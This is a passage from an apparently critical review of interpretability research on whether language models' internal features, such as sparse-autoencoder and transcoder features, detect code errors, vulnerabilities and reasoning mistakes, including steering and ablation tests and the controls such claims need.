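They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. As it rose from 0 to 1.4, the failure detector's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986. They attribute this to anomalies remaining detectable despite the randomness. But the detector reads the prompt's last token, before the model has sampled anything, so temperature can't affect what it reads, only whether the generated program works. More randomness usually means more broken programs, and if about 97% of them failed, a detector that flagged every program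 would score 0.986. A higher failure rate would also explain why the success detector got worse as the temperature rose.

The timing of the measurement also casts doubt on how the features are described. Tahimic and Cheng write that the failure feature detects irregularities typical of errors, and that the success feature responds to neatly formatted wrong code as if it were correct. But they measured the features at a token where the model had not yet written any code. Their description draws on the words that each feature makes more likely as output, such as "None" for the failure feature, and a feature may respond to something other than what it promotes.

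In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) describe an asymmetry in the opposite direction. They traced how Gemma-2-2b classifies 472 C and C++ functions as safe or vulnerable. The five attention heads (parallel units of an attention block) that behaved most differently on the two classes all responded more strongly to safe functions. Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that the model mainly recognises safe patterns, such as checks on input size, and infers a flaw when these are missing.

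The paper's ablations fit poorly with the explanation that the model answers "vulnerable" when it finds no safety signal. When one of the five heads was disabled, the share of vulnerable functions the model classified correctly fell from 100% to 61.5%, while the share for safe functions fell only to 95.1%. Under that explanation, disabling a safety head should have made the model answer "vulnerable" more often, not less often. It remains an open question whether small models represent faults or correct patterns whose absence suggests a fault.

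The activations probably hold more information about coming failures than Tahimic and Cheng's single features capture. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-4B's activations at the last prompt token, using 444 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. It still reached 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the part of the activations that length predicts linearly.

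The comparison is loose because both the model and the problems differ. LiveCodeBench mixes easy, medium and hard problems, so a probe that detects difficulty should do well on it. Still, prompt length alone did better on LiveCodeBench than the chosen dictionary features did on MBPP. Di Cicco also wanted to know whether successful repairs can be detected in the activations, but Qwen repaired only 20 of its 266 failed programs, which was too few to tell.

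### Steering fixes some programs and breaks more

Tahimic and Cheng also steered the model with the two features they had selected by separation score. For the "correct" direction, they chose the strength that repaired the most programs. Steering at this strength fixed 4.04% of the programs that had failed and broke 14.66% of those that had worked.

These percentages refer to groups of very different sizes, so counts are easier to compare. Out of 1,000 problems, Gemma fails 701 and solves 299. Steering fixes about 28 of the failing programs and breaks about 44 of the working ones, which lowers the pass rate from 29.9% to about 28%. In the chat model, the same direction fixed 2.93% of failing programs, or about 18 per 1,000 problems, before subtracting any it broke.

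Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the failure detector predicts an error. Assuming steering still fixes 4.04% of failing programs and breaks 14.66% of correct ones, this would help overall only if more than 78% of the flagged programs would fail without steering. The detector's precision is 70%, and since it flags nearly everything, selective steering would be almost the same as constant steering. Even a perfect detector would raise the pass rate by only 2.8 percentage points.

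It is also unclear how much the direction itself matters. Many failing programs are probably close to a correct one, and many working programs are close to a wrong one, so almost any disturbance will fix some programs and break others. A separate experiment supports this. Tahimic and Cheng removed an unrelated control direction from the model, which fixed 5.5% of the failing programs and broke 19.0% of the working ones, about the same ratio of breakages to repairs as with steering. They also steered with the control feature at the same strength, but it comes from layer 1 and the "correct" feature from layer 16, and the same strength can disturb the two layers to very different degrees.

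Some repairs changed a program's logic, which may indicate a more specific effect. One function was supposed to count the letters in a text but returned zero for each letter. After steering, the model wrote a loop that counted them. The repair is real, but a disturbance to the model could also have produced it by chance.

The "incorrect" direction failed more clearly. Its best strength was 287, compared with 29 for the "correct" one, and at that strength the model repeated the character "8". The words the feature promotes are mostly versions of "eight". Tahimic and Cheng accept that the separation score didn't find a feature for incorrect code.

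They also measured how steering shifts the model's attention between parts of the prompt. Steering towards "correct" raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and steering towards "incorrect" lowered it by 12.7. Attention to the problem description fell in both cases. They conclude that successful programs depend on attention to the tests rather than to the description, and they recommend prompts with more test examples. However, the steering that raised attention to the tests also lowered the overall pass rate, and the drop under "incorrect" steering was measured in a model that had stopped producing sensible output. Removing the tests or the description from the prompt and counting how many programs pass would compare their importance more directly.

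### A correctness mechanism or a code-writing one?

The largest causal effect in the study comes from weight orthogonalization, which permanently prevents a model from writing a given direction to its residual stream. Let d be the direction, scaled to length 1. Every matrix that writes to the stream is changed so that an output y becomes

y − (y · d) d

This resembles ablation, but it applies in every layer and at every token.

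The model clearly depends on the "correct" direction for something, because removing it broke 83.6% of the programs that had worked, while removing the control direction broke 19.0%. Per 1,000 problems, that is about 250 of the 299 working programs, compared with 57.

Afterwards, the model produced comments or empty output in place of working code. The comments were still relevant to the task, so Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model kept its knowledge of the task but could no longer produce executable code. They describe the direction as necessary for generating code, which is a fair reading but differs from the claim in the paper's title. The output suggests that the model lost something more basic than a mechanism for correctness, since a model that lost only that would be expected to keep writing programs, but with more mistakes.

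The feature mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment markers, which is also consistent with a role in starting or laying out code. Such a feature could pass every test in the study without representing correctness. If Gemma sometimes fails a problem because it doesn't begin a proper program, a feature for "code starts here" would be active more often on solved problems. Strengthening it would fix a few failed attempts, and removing it would break nearly every solution.

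Two further measurements could distinguish these explanations. The first is the pass rate among outputs that still contain a complete function. If orthogonalization doesn't change this rate, the direction matters for writing code rather than for getting it right. The second is the model's accuracy at judging finished programs, which doesn't require it to write code. If the direction is part of a correctness mechanism, orthogonalization should affect this accuracy too.

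A model could also detect a flaw in its own code without avoiding it. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared the tokens that code models were writing with an internal direction for insecure code, and found that the signal was often present while the models wrote insecure code. This is closer to noticing one's own mistake than anything in the Gemma experiments. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) treats security and correctness as separate properties, locating a direction for each and adding both during generation.

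### Do detectors carry over to other programming languages?

The Java and Python studies each cover one language. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three, using transcoders for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b. The model wrote solutions to MBPP problems in Python and to translated versions in Java and C++. For each line of code, He and colleagues built an attribution graph, a map of how active features contribute to one another and to the next output. They trained a classifier on summary statistics of these graphs, such as the number of active features and how densely they connect. GPT-4o judged which lines were wrong.

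| Test language | AUROC, trained on the same language | AUROC, trained on another language |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.59–0.62 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.57–0.59 |

The classifiers' average AUROC falls from 0.73 within a language to 0.58 across languages. Only about a third of the advantage over chance survives, even though the three sets of tasks are equivalent, which should make transfer easier. He and colleagues describe the transfer as robust and write of universal signs of error, because the transferred classifiers beat the model's own token probabilities in every case. The AUROC values are consistent with a small shared signal, but most of what the classifier learned seems to be specific to a language.

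The study also tests causation in one case. Gemma wrote a binary search with the line `high = mid`, which can loop forever, instead of the correct `high = mid - 1`. Suppressing one transcoder feature made the model write the correct line. He and colleagues interpret this feature as a "greedy matching" habit that overrode the careful arithmetic. If they are right, the feature helped cause the bug, which is different from detecting it.

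AUROC at least shows when a detector fails to transfer. F1 can hide it completely, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to report whether C and C++ code is vulnerable, and tested them on other languages. Their detectors are whole models rather than dictionary features, but any detector trained in one language could fail in the same way. For Qwen3-8B on 2,740 Java programs, the results were:

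| Fine-tuning on C and C++ | F1 on Java | Safe Java programs flagged as vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 76.3% |
| About 3,100 examples | 0.688 | 86.6% |
| About 70,700 examples | 0.681 | 100% |

After the longest training, the model labeled every Java program in the test set as vulnerable. Because 51.6% of those programs are vulnerable, this gives an F1 of 0.681 (2p/(1 + p), with p = 0.516), which is higher than the score before any fine-tuning. On Python, the model with the shorter training flagged 85.8% of safe programs as vulnerable.

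Chen and colleagues think that fine-tuning taught the models to react to surface cues in C and C++, such as the names of particular functions. To test this, they gave the Qwen model with the shorter training the Java programs as syntax trees, which show the structure of the code, instead of ordinary text. The false alarm rate fell from 86.6% to 58.3%. Recall, the share of real vulnerabilities the model caught, also fell, from 94.8% to 72.3%, but the gap between recall and the false alarm rate widened from 8 to 14 percentage points. Syntax trees didn't help the model that hadn't been fine-tuned, which flagged 99.9% of safe programs.

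The pattern is especially clear for flaws in Python code that generates random numbers. The false-alarm rate rose from 5.2% before fine-tuning to 56.2% afterwards, and fell back to 5.2% when the model was given syntax trees instead of ordinary text. So the model could still tell most of the safe programs from flawed ones, but ordinary text triggered what it had learned from C and C++.

Newer work with SAEs covers more languages but doesn't settle whether the features transfer. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained SAEs on the activations of four models with an extra term in the loss that rewards features for separating vulnerable from safe code. Because this training partly builds the features to be detectors, their success shows that a layer contains information about whether code is vulnerable, but not that the model has a vulnerability feature of its own. The detectors also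 needed about 220 features to recover 95% of their peak performance.

On BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions in which about one test case in 18 is vulnerable, the best detector reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.11 for flagging everything. With the same four models, the correlation between predicted and true labels on BigVul was 0.60 to 0.65 for an SAE trained without labels and 0.36 to 0.42 for a linear probe. This comparison is better evidence for dictionary features than the Java or MBPP study provides. But on PrimeVul, another C and C++ collection with more careful labels, the best F1 was only 0.24, even though Shan and colleagues trained separate detectors for it.

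Shan and colleagues' multilingual test used PreciseBugs, which spans 13 languages. The best F1 was 0.367, compared with about 0.33 for flagging every program, and the correlation with the true labels was 0.12. They conclude that their method learns universal features of defects instead of the syntax of particular languages. However, the training data also mixed languages, so a detector could have learned separate cues for each. Some of the test sets are also tiny. The Kotlin set has six programs, one of which is vulnerable. Testing transfer between languages would require leaving a language out of the training data and including enough safe programs in that language to measure false alarms.

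## How can one tell a failure feature from a coincidence?

The failure detector for Gemma's Python programs looked reliable mainly because most of the programs failed. A feature can also beat the base rate easily and still have nothing to do with failing. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, for example, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found a feature that fired 56 times more strongly when GPT-2 Small was about to fail. They thought of a plausible mechanism, but it failed all three controls they ran.

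### A feature that fired on failures

The task was indirect object identification, in which the model has to name, in one word, the person who receives an object. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to find the answer.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 prompts by combining sentence templates, first names, places and eight objects. The model named the right person in 239 of them (79.7%) and failed in 61. For each prompt, they recorded 24,576 dictionary features at the input to layer 8, averaged over the last three tokens. After they corrected for the number of features, 146 differed significantly between the failed and successful prompts.

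Feature 17,491 differed most between failed and successful prompts, with mean activations of 10.28 and 0.18 respectively (Cohen's d = 2.93). Its activation was measured before the model answered, so the timing is consistent with the feature predicting failure.

Neuronpedia's label for the feature refers to cryptographic keys, and one of the eight objects was "the keys". GPT-2 Small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature was active on 42 failed prompts and 3 successful ones, which exactly matches the counts for the keys prompts. It was essentially inactive on the other objects, so it missed all 19 of their failures.

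Based on these counts, a variable that is 1 if the prompt contains the word "keys" and 0 otherwise predicts failure with a d of 2.91 and an AUROC of 0.838. The feature's AUROC was 0.839, so it predicts failure about as well as the presence of the word does.

The researchers' first explanation was that the cryptographic meaning of "keys" interferes with the task. A simpler explanation may be that "the keys to" often continues with whatever the keys open, as in "the keys to the car", and the scoring counts any answer other than the right name as a failure. In that case, GPT-2 Small may not have lost track of the people. Reading its answers to the 45 prompts would show whether this is right.

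### What the three controls can show

As a first control, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the feature, removing its contribution at every token of the 45 prompts about keys. If the feature were causing the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% the model achieved with other objects. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.

This rules out the simplest causal account, in which the failures depend on this one feature at this layer. The paper lists three readings that remain possible:

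- The model has already gone wrong by layer 8, and the feature is a by-product of reading the word "keys".
- Several features share the effect, so removing one changes little.
- The intervention that would restore accuracy is at an earlier layer.

In the paper's figures, the next nine features on the list have d values between 2.66 and 2.90, close to the 2.91 for the word alone, so most of them probably mark "keys" as well. Ablating all ten features together would be an easy follow-up.

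The paper concludes that the feature isn't a sufficient cause of failure, but ablation tests whether the feature is necessary for failure. To test sufficiency, one would switch the feature on in prompts about a drink or a book and see whether the model starts to fail.

An ablation can also fail because of the dictionary. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features that each fire on a single vocabulary item. This should make the model less likely to produce that item, and it did in 178 of 208 layer conditions. With the LlamaScope family of dictionaries, however, the item's rank among possible next tokens returned to within a factor of two of its original value 96–98% of the time. Cho and colleagues describe those features as locally redundant.

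The second control compared the dictionary with the raw activations. A logistic regression on the 768 residual stream activations predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929. Logistic regressions on the dictionary features reached 0.927 with the top 100 features and 0.933 with all 24,576. The top ten features together scored 0.837, no better than the top one alone, as one would expect if they all mark the same word.

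A plain probe would have found everything about failure that the dictionary found. But this control can't rule out a coincidence, because the raw activations also represent the word "keys", so a probe might match the feature whether it tracks failure or only that word. A more informative baseline would be a classifier given only the object, the names and the template. If it also scored 0.93, the wording of the prompts could account for all of the predictive power.

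For the third control, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran the audit with five random seeds, each giving a different set of 300 prompts. The failure rate on prompts with the word "keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, so the effect of the word is real. But feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run.

The change of top feature isn't strong evidence against the original result. The features that replaced it had ranked second, third and fifth in the original run, and when ten features are nearly tied, a new sample can easily reorder them. The control shows that feature 17,491 has no special status, but it can't rule out a coincidence that several features share. It also doesn't test whether the feature would reappear in a newly trained dictionary, because the seeds changed only the prompts.

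The researchers discovered the coincidence by checking which prompts activated the feature. When they repeated the analysis without the keys prompts, only 5 features differed significantly, and the largest d was 1.40. Most of the original 146 features had depended on one word, although with only 19 failures left, a general failure signal could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Words can stand in for other abstract features

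The same problem affects features for reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features as many earlier studies had, by comparing their activity on worked solutions with their activity on ordinary web text. They took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Then they inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text without reasoning.

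Between 45% and 90% of the features responded at least weakly (d of at least 0.2), counting each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting the tokens. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 features out of each 100 responded strongly (d of at least 0.8).

Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test whether 248 of the remaining features detected reasoning. The model proposed what each feature detected and then wrote two kinds of counterexamples: text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its maximum, and reasoning reworded so that it barely activated the feature. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

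This is a strict test, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and even a good feature may have a few. Running the procedure on an uncontroversial feature, such as one for a famous landmark, would show whether any feature can pass it.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect dictionaries to pick up verbal cues. Suppose the activations during some behaviour combine a cue that always points in the same direction with a remainder that varies from case to case across many dimensions. In their idealised model, the sparsity penalty λ shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets the smaller ones to zero.

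With λ = 0.2, a cue of size 1 shrinks to 0.9. A remainder of the same overall size, spread over 400 dimensions, has coefficients of about 1/√400 = 0.05 each. Most of these are below the cutoff of 0.1, so the penalty removes them, and about 1% of the remainder's squared size is left.

Failure may well fit this description. A proof, a program and a flight booking go wrong in different ways, but words such as "error" and "sorry" recur in all three. So a dictionary could have clear features for these words even if the model represented failure across many directions. But the calculation takes the dictionary's directions as given, so it doesn't show what an SAE would learn.

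### Choosing features by what they do

A label can accurately describe what activates a feature but poorly predict how the feature affects the model's behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores. Both use a list of the tokens that the feature's direction would make most likely if fed directly into the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list.

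The output score measures whether strengthening the feature really promotes those tokens. Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turned the feature up sharply. For the highest-ranked token on the feature's list, let p be its probability, r its rank and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Then

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

and the output score is P with steering minus P without it.

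In the experiments, one feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Weak steering did nothing useful, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write fluently about a girl's hair. Few features scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical of early layers, while high output scores were typical of late layers.

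Selecting features by output score improved results on AxBench, a steering benchmark, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement over other researchers' published results. In the paper's own runs, the best filter multiplied the average score by 1.9 in one layer (from 0.293 to 0.546) and by 1.2 in another (from 0.387 to 0.470). A lenient filter may remove nothing. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), all 300 candidate features from one Llama model passed an output-score threshold of 0.01.

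Later work supports the idea that features that detect a behaviour well can still be poor at steering it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find features for 20 concepts. The best agent scored 92.9 for how well its features separated a concept from similar texts, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The best steering score among the agents was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features.

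The output score is higher for features that promote particular words, which is a drawback when looking for failure features. A feature that makes the model write "error" could score well, while one that makes an agent recheck its work might score poorly. Features in the middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues expected to find the most abstract ones, tend to score low on both measures. The output score is therefore a good way to find features that steer the topic of a text, but a low score is weak evidence that a feature isn't a failure feature.

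### One strength can mislead

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at a single strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) recommend testing several strengths and, at each one, comparing the single feature with a group of features and with random directions.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B fired most strongly on passages in which the model denied having thoughts or feelings, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient:

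| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Turning the feature up to +500 made the disclaimers disappear, which shouldn't happen if the feature simply produced them. The model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead. Most of this text was repetitive, and only 12 of 96 answers met the paper's standard for intact language, compared with 89 without steering.

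A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, and a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text stayed coherent. Nobody knows how common such switches are. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other convincing case, but Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths where a switch might have appeared.

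The usual automatic check for broken text, which looks for very short answers and looping words, found no problems with the Qwen answers at +500, but their vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. This matters particularly for failure features, because if steering makes an agent fail more often, the feature may represent failure, or the steering may have damaged the model's ability to write.

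Steering several features at once can also have effects that steering each one alone does not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in a Qwen model while it wrote recipes and other instructions. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of −500 left the instructions intact, but suppressing all three sometimes filled them with meaningless codes. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the model was steered along random directions that distorted the activations equally. Suppressing five other sets of three features produced no codes in 360 answers.

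The result makes a shared effect in the GPT-2 audit more plausible, although subtracting a large fixed amount is a stronger intervention than ablation. But suppressing a group of features can also do more damage than suppressing one because it causes more distortion. When the researchers suppressed a single feature in Llama-3.1-8B hard enough to match the distortion from suppressing three, the damage was about the same.

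### Concepts, functions and side effects

A feature can affect a model's output without always pushing it in the same direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish features tied to fixed information, such as a city's country, from features tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. A copying feature has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next.

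They removed one feature of Gemma-2-2B at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. To measure consistency, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

C = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σᵢ≠ₖ vᵢ · vₖ

Here n is the number of contexts and vᵢ is the change in context i, scaled to length 1. C is 1 if every removal has the same effect apart from its size, and near 0 if the effects are unrelated.

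Consistent effects were rare for both kinds of feature. The effects shared a single direction for 25 of the 10,632 country features with enough data, and for 3 of the 239 operation features. Effects stayed mostly within a few directions for about 19% of the country features, compared with 3 of the 239 operation features (about 1%).

When Hoang and colleagues ablated 9 of the operation features together, accuracy still fell from 100% to 18.4% on a task that required matching words to labels given in the prompt. Ablating 9 random features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

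A real failure feature might well have no consistent effect on the next token, because the correction it triggers would need different words in a proof than in a program. Its effects would show up in behaviour such as rechecking a step.

Steering can also disturb behaviour unrelated to the feature's concept. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models, using measurements that take little compute, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles others in the dictionary. Duan then steered each feature and measured how consistently it changed the output across contexts, and how many later features it disturbed per unit of effect.

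In GPT-2 Small, features that Duan's method predicted to be clean were more consistent than those it predicted to be messy (0.610 against 0.538, where 1 is perfect) and disturbed fewer other features (3.5 against 4.0). In Llama-3.1-8B, the features predicted to be clean also disturbed fewer others but weren't significantly more consistent (0.220 against 0.212). The most useful predictor also differed between the models. The method could help researchers choose comparison features with similar expected side effects, but they would have to refit it for each model and dictionary.

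### Controls for a general failure feature

A claim that a feature represents failure in general should pass at least six controls.

- Matched base rates. The test should contain equal numbers of failures and successes for each type of prompt, so that neither the overall failure rate nor a word like "keys" can produce the result. In the GPT-2 audit, only 3 keys prompts succeeded, so a matched test would need many more of them.
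- Held-out tasks. Researchers should choose the feature and its threshold on some tasks, then test both without changes on tasks with a different vocabulary and format. Feature 17,491 would have failed as soon as the object changed.
- A raw-activation baseline. A probe trained on the same examples should face the same held-out tasks, alongside a classifier that sees only surface properties such as words and length.
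- Random-feature steering. Other features and random directions should have less effect at the same strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two useful comparisons: directions built from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupt unrelated prompts equally. Comparisons with random directions are especially important because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that partly random dictionaries can match trained ones in some editing tests.
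- Ablation. Removing the feature at its natural strength, alone and together with similar features, should change how the model responds to failure more than removing equally active features does. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the effect on the target by the average effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 indicates general damage.
- Dose-response. The effect should grow with steering strength while the text stays coherent, and it should grow more reliably than for random features. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The effect rose steadily over three strengths in 51.8% of cases, but so did 46.6% of cases with random features. The strengths should also stay moderate. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one random direction partly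 suppressed a model's refusals once the push was larger than the activations themselves.

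## Is there one error signal for all kinds of reasoning, or many?

Language models often write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These chains are useful for testing whether a general error feature exists, because the same model can make mistakes in logic, arithmetic and word problems. If an error detector trained on one of these relies on a single general signal, it should lose little accuracy when applied to the others without retraining.

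Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, ran this test with transcoder features. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), worked fairly well when trained and tested on the same kind of reasoning, but mostly badly when tested on a different kind. In other studies, some probes of raw activations have transferred better, though their performance usually still dropped a lot.

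### How Circuit-based Reasoning Verification works

Zhao and colleagues replaced every MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 strongest active on any token. The modified model solved Boolean expressions such as `(True and False) or True`, arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and the school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark. The researchers split each solution into steps and processed each step as follows:

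1. They drew an attribution graph, the map of contributions that *CodeCircuit* also uses, with the input tokens, the active features and the likeliest next tokens as its nodes. They traced the graph backwards from the model's output at the last token of the step, and kept the parts that accounted for about 80% of the influence on that output.
2. They reduced the graph to a fixed list of statistics, such as the number of active features, their mean and maximum activation, how many lie in each layer, and how densely the graph connects.
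3. They gave these statistics to a classifier made of many small decision trees, which labelled the step right or wrong.

To train and test the classifier, they needed to know which steps were wrong. For logic and arithmetic, they kept a step only if a larger Llama model and an automatic check of the expression's value agreed on its label. For word problems, they relied on the larger model alone. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a later step can be a correct calculation with a wrong number.

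| | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Wrong steps | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC of CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| AUROC of the best other method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors | 79.2% | 37.1% | 79.6% |

Errors are so rare that even the arithmetic detector would mostly raise false alarms. Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are wrong. A threshold that catches 114 of them also flags about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the alarms are right. For Boolean logic, about one alarm in 400 is right. The Boolean test set also contains only around 50 wrong steps, so its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04.

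CRV's lead over simpler methods may be partly due to weak baselines. A linear probe on the average activation of each step scored only 0.53 to 0.56. For logic and word problems, this probe worked best on the token embeddings, which come before any of the model's computation. Other researchers have had much more success with raw activations, so these results don't show that error detection needs transcoders.

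Zhao and colleagues also computed the graph at the last token before each step began, before any mistake in that step was in the text. The AUROC was 0.687 for logic, 0.860 for arithmetic and 0.703 for word problems. For word problems, predicting failure this way was as accurate as judging the finished step. Some of this accuracy may only reflect difficulty, since the model solves 95% of arithmetic expressions with three operators but 53% of those with ten. When the researchers judged finished arithmetic steps separately for five, seven and ten operators, CRV still outperformed the other methods, so expression length doesn't fully explain the results.

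### Training on one kind of reasoning and testing on another

The AUROC fell in every case when the classifier had to judge a kind of reasoning it had not seen:

| Tested on | Trained on Boolean logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on word problems | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.458 | 0.652 |
| Arithmetic | 0.696 | 0.925 | 0.551 | 0.905 |
| Word problems | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.706 |

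The AUROC averaged 0.795 within a domain and 0.556 across domains, so about a fifth of the advantage over chance remained across domains. Zhao and colleagues conclude that error signatures are highly domain-specific.

However, transfer varied between tasks. Between logic and arithmetic, nearly half of the advantage survived in both directions. To and from word problems, the average was 0.506, so nothing survived. The logic and arithmetic problems also share a format. Both give the model a nested expression to work through from the innermost brackets, while the word problems are in ordinary English. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) warns that if every kind of reasoning comes from its own dataset, the effect of the reasoning can't be distinguished from the effect of the format. Both the partial transfer and the failed transfer could therefore be due to format. Word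 problems that require exactly the same calculations as the arithmetic expressions would help to separate the two effects.

The classifier trained on all three domains did about as well as the single-domain classifiers on arithmetic and word problems, and clearly worse on logic. Its performance isn't evidence for a shared error signal, because decision trees can learn a separate rule for each domain and use the graph's general shape to select which one to apply.

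The choice of statistics could also hide a shared signal. Suppose a wrong step always adds 20 active features to the graph, but correct steps have 100 active features in arithmetic and 300 in word problems. A tree trained on arithmetic might learn that more than 110 features means an error. It would then flag every word-problem step and score 0.5, even though errors have the same effect in both domains. Subtracting each domain's average from the statistics before training would test for this.

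A more basic limit is that the classifier's inputs don't identify which features are active. They include only totals, averages and measures of the graph's shape, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A graph can contain up to 4,096 feature nodes. If one of them were a general error feature that fired on every wrong step in all three domains, it would raise the count of active features by one and barely change the other statistics. So the experiment is evidence that errors don't change the overall shape of the computation in the same way across domains, but it provides little evidence about whether a general error feature exists.

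### Two corrected calculations

Zhao and colleagues used the graphs to fix two wrong steps. In one case, the model was given `7 * ((5 + 9) + 7)`. It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 when it should have added 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and its most important statistics pointed to an unusually strong feature in a late layer. The researchers identified it as feature 91814 in the last layer, which they associate with multiplication. When they clamped the feature to zero, the model added 7 and reached the right answer, 147.

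Given `-(5 + (4 * 9))`, the model computed 41 for the bracket, but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. This time the statistics suggested that the multiplication signal was too weak. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead.

In both cases, they chose the feature by hand, guided by the classifier and their interpretation of the feature. They report no success rate over a larger set of errors and no comparison with random features, and they call the first repair a proof of concept.

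Even if such repairs work reliably, they don't involve an error feature. A multiplication feature was too active in one mistake and not active enough in the other, so no particular activation level indicates an error. The feature helped cause the mistakes, much like the transcoder feature behind the faulty binary search in *CodeCircuit*.

### How far do other detectors carry over?

The largest test of transfer covers 25 tasks, from arithmetic and logic to film recommendations. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each question twice, once asking for a chain of thought and once for the answer alone. They copied the activations at one token of the chain into the last position of the answer-only prompt. They labelled the copied state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly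 and "failed" if it didn't, and trained a probe on each task to tell the two apart.

The Llama probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 on the task they were trained on, 0.71 on a different task of the same type, such as another logic task, and 0.65 on a task of a different type. For both models, probes scored above chance on 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks. Arithmetic shared the least with the rest, with Llama scores of 0.55 to 0.63 whether the probes were trained or tested on it.

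This result supports a shared signal much more strongly than CRV's does, but the label has a different meaning. A state can be "recovering" because the model has already worked out the answer by that token. In that case, the probes detect that an answer is ready, which is closer to a completion signal than to an error signal.

A steering experiment fits this reading. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction from that question's recovering and failed states, then rotated the last state of the answer-only prompt towards it. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%. But they built these directions from states already known to produce the right answer, so the directions may largely contain that answer. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, which should cancel the individual answers and keep anything general, accuracy stayed at 46%.

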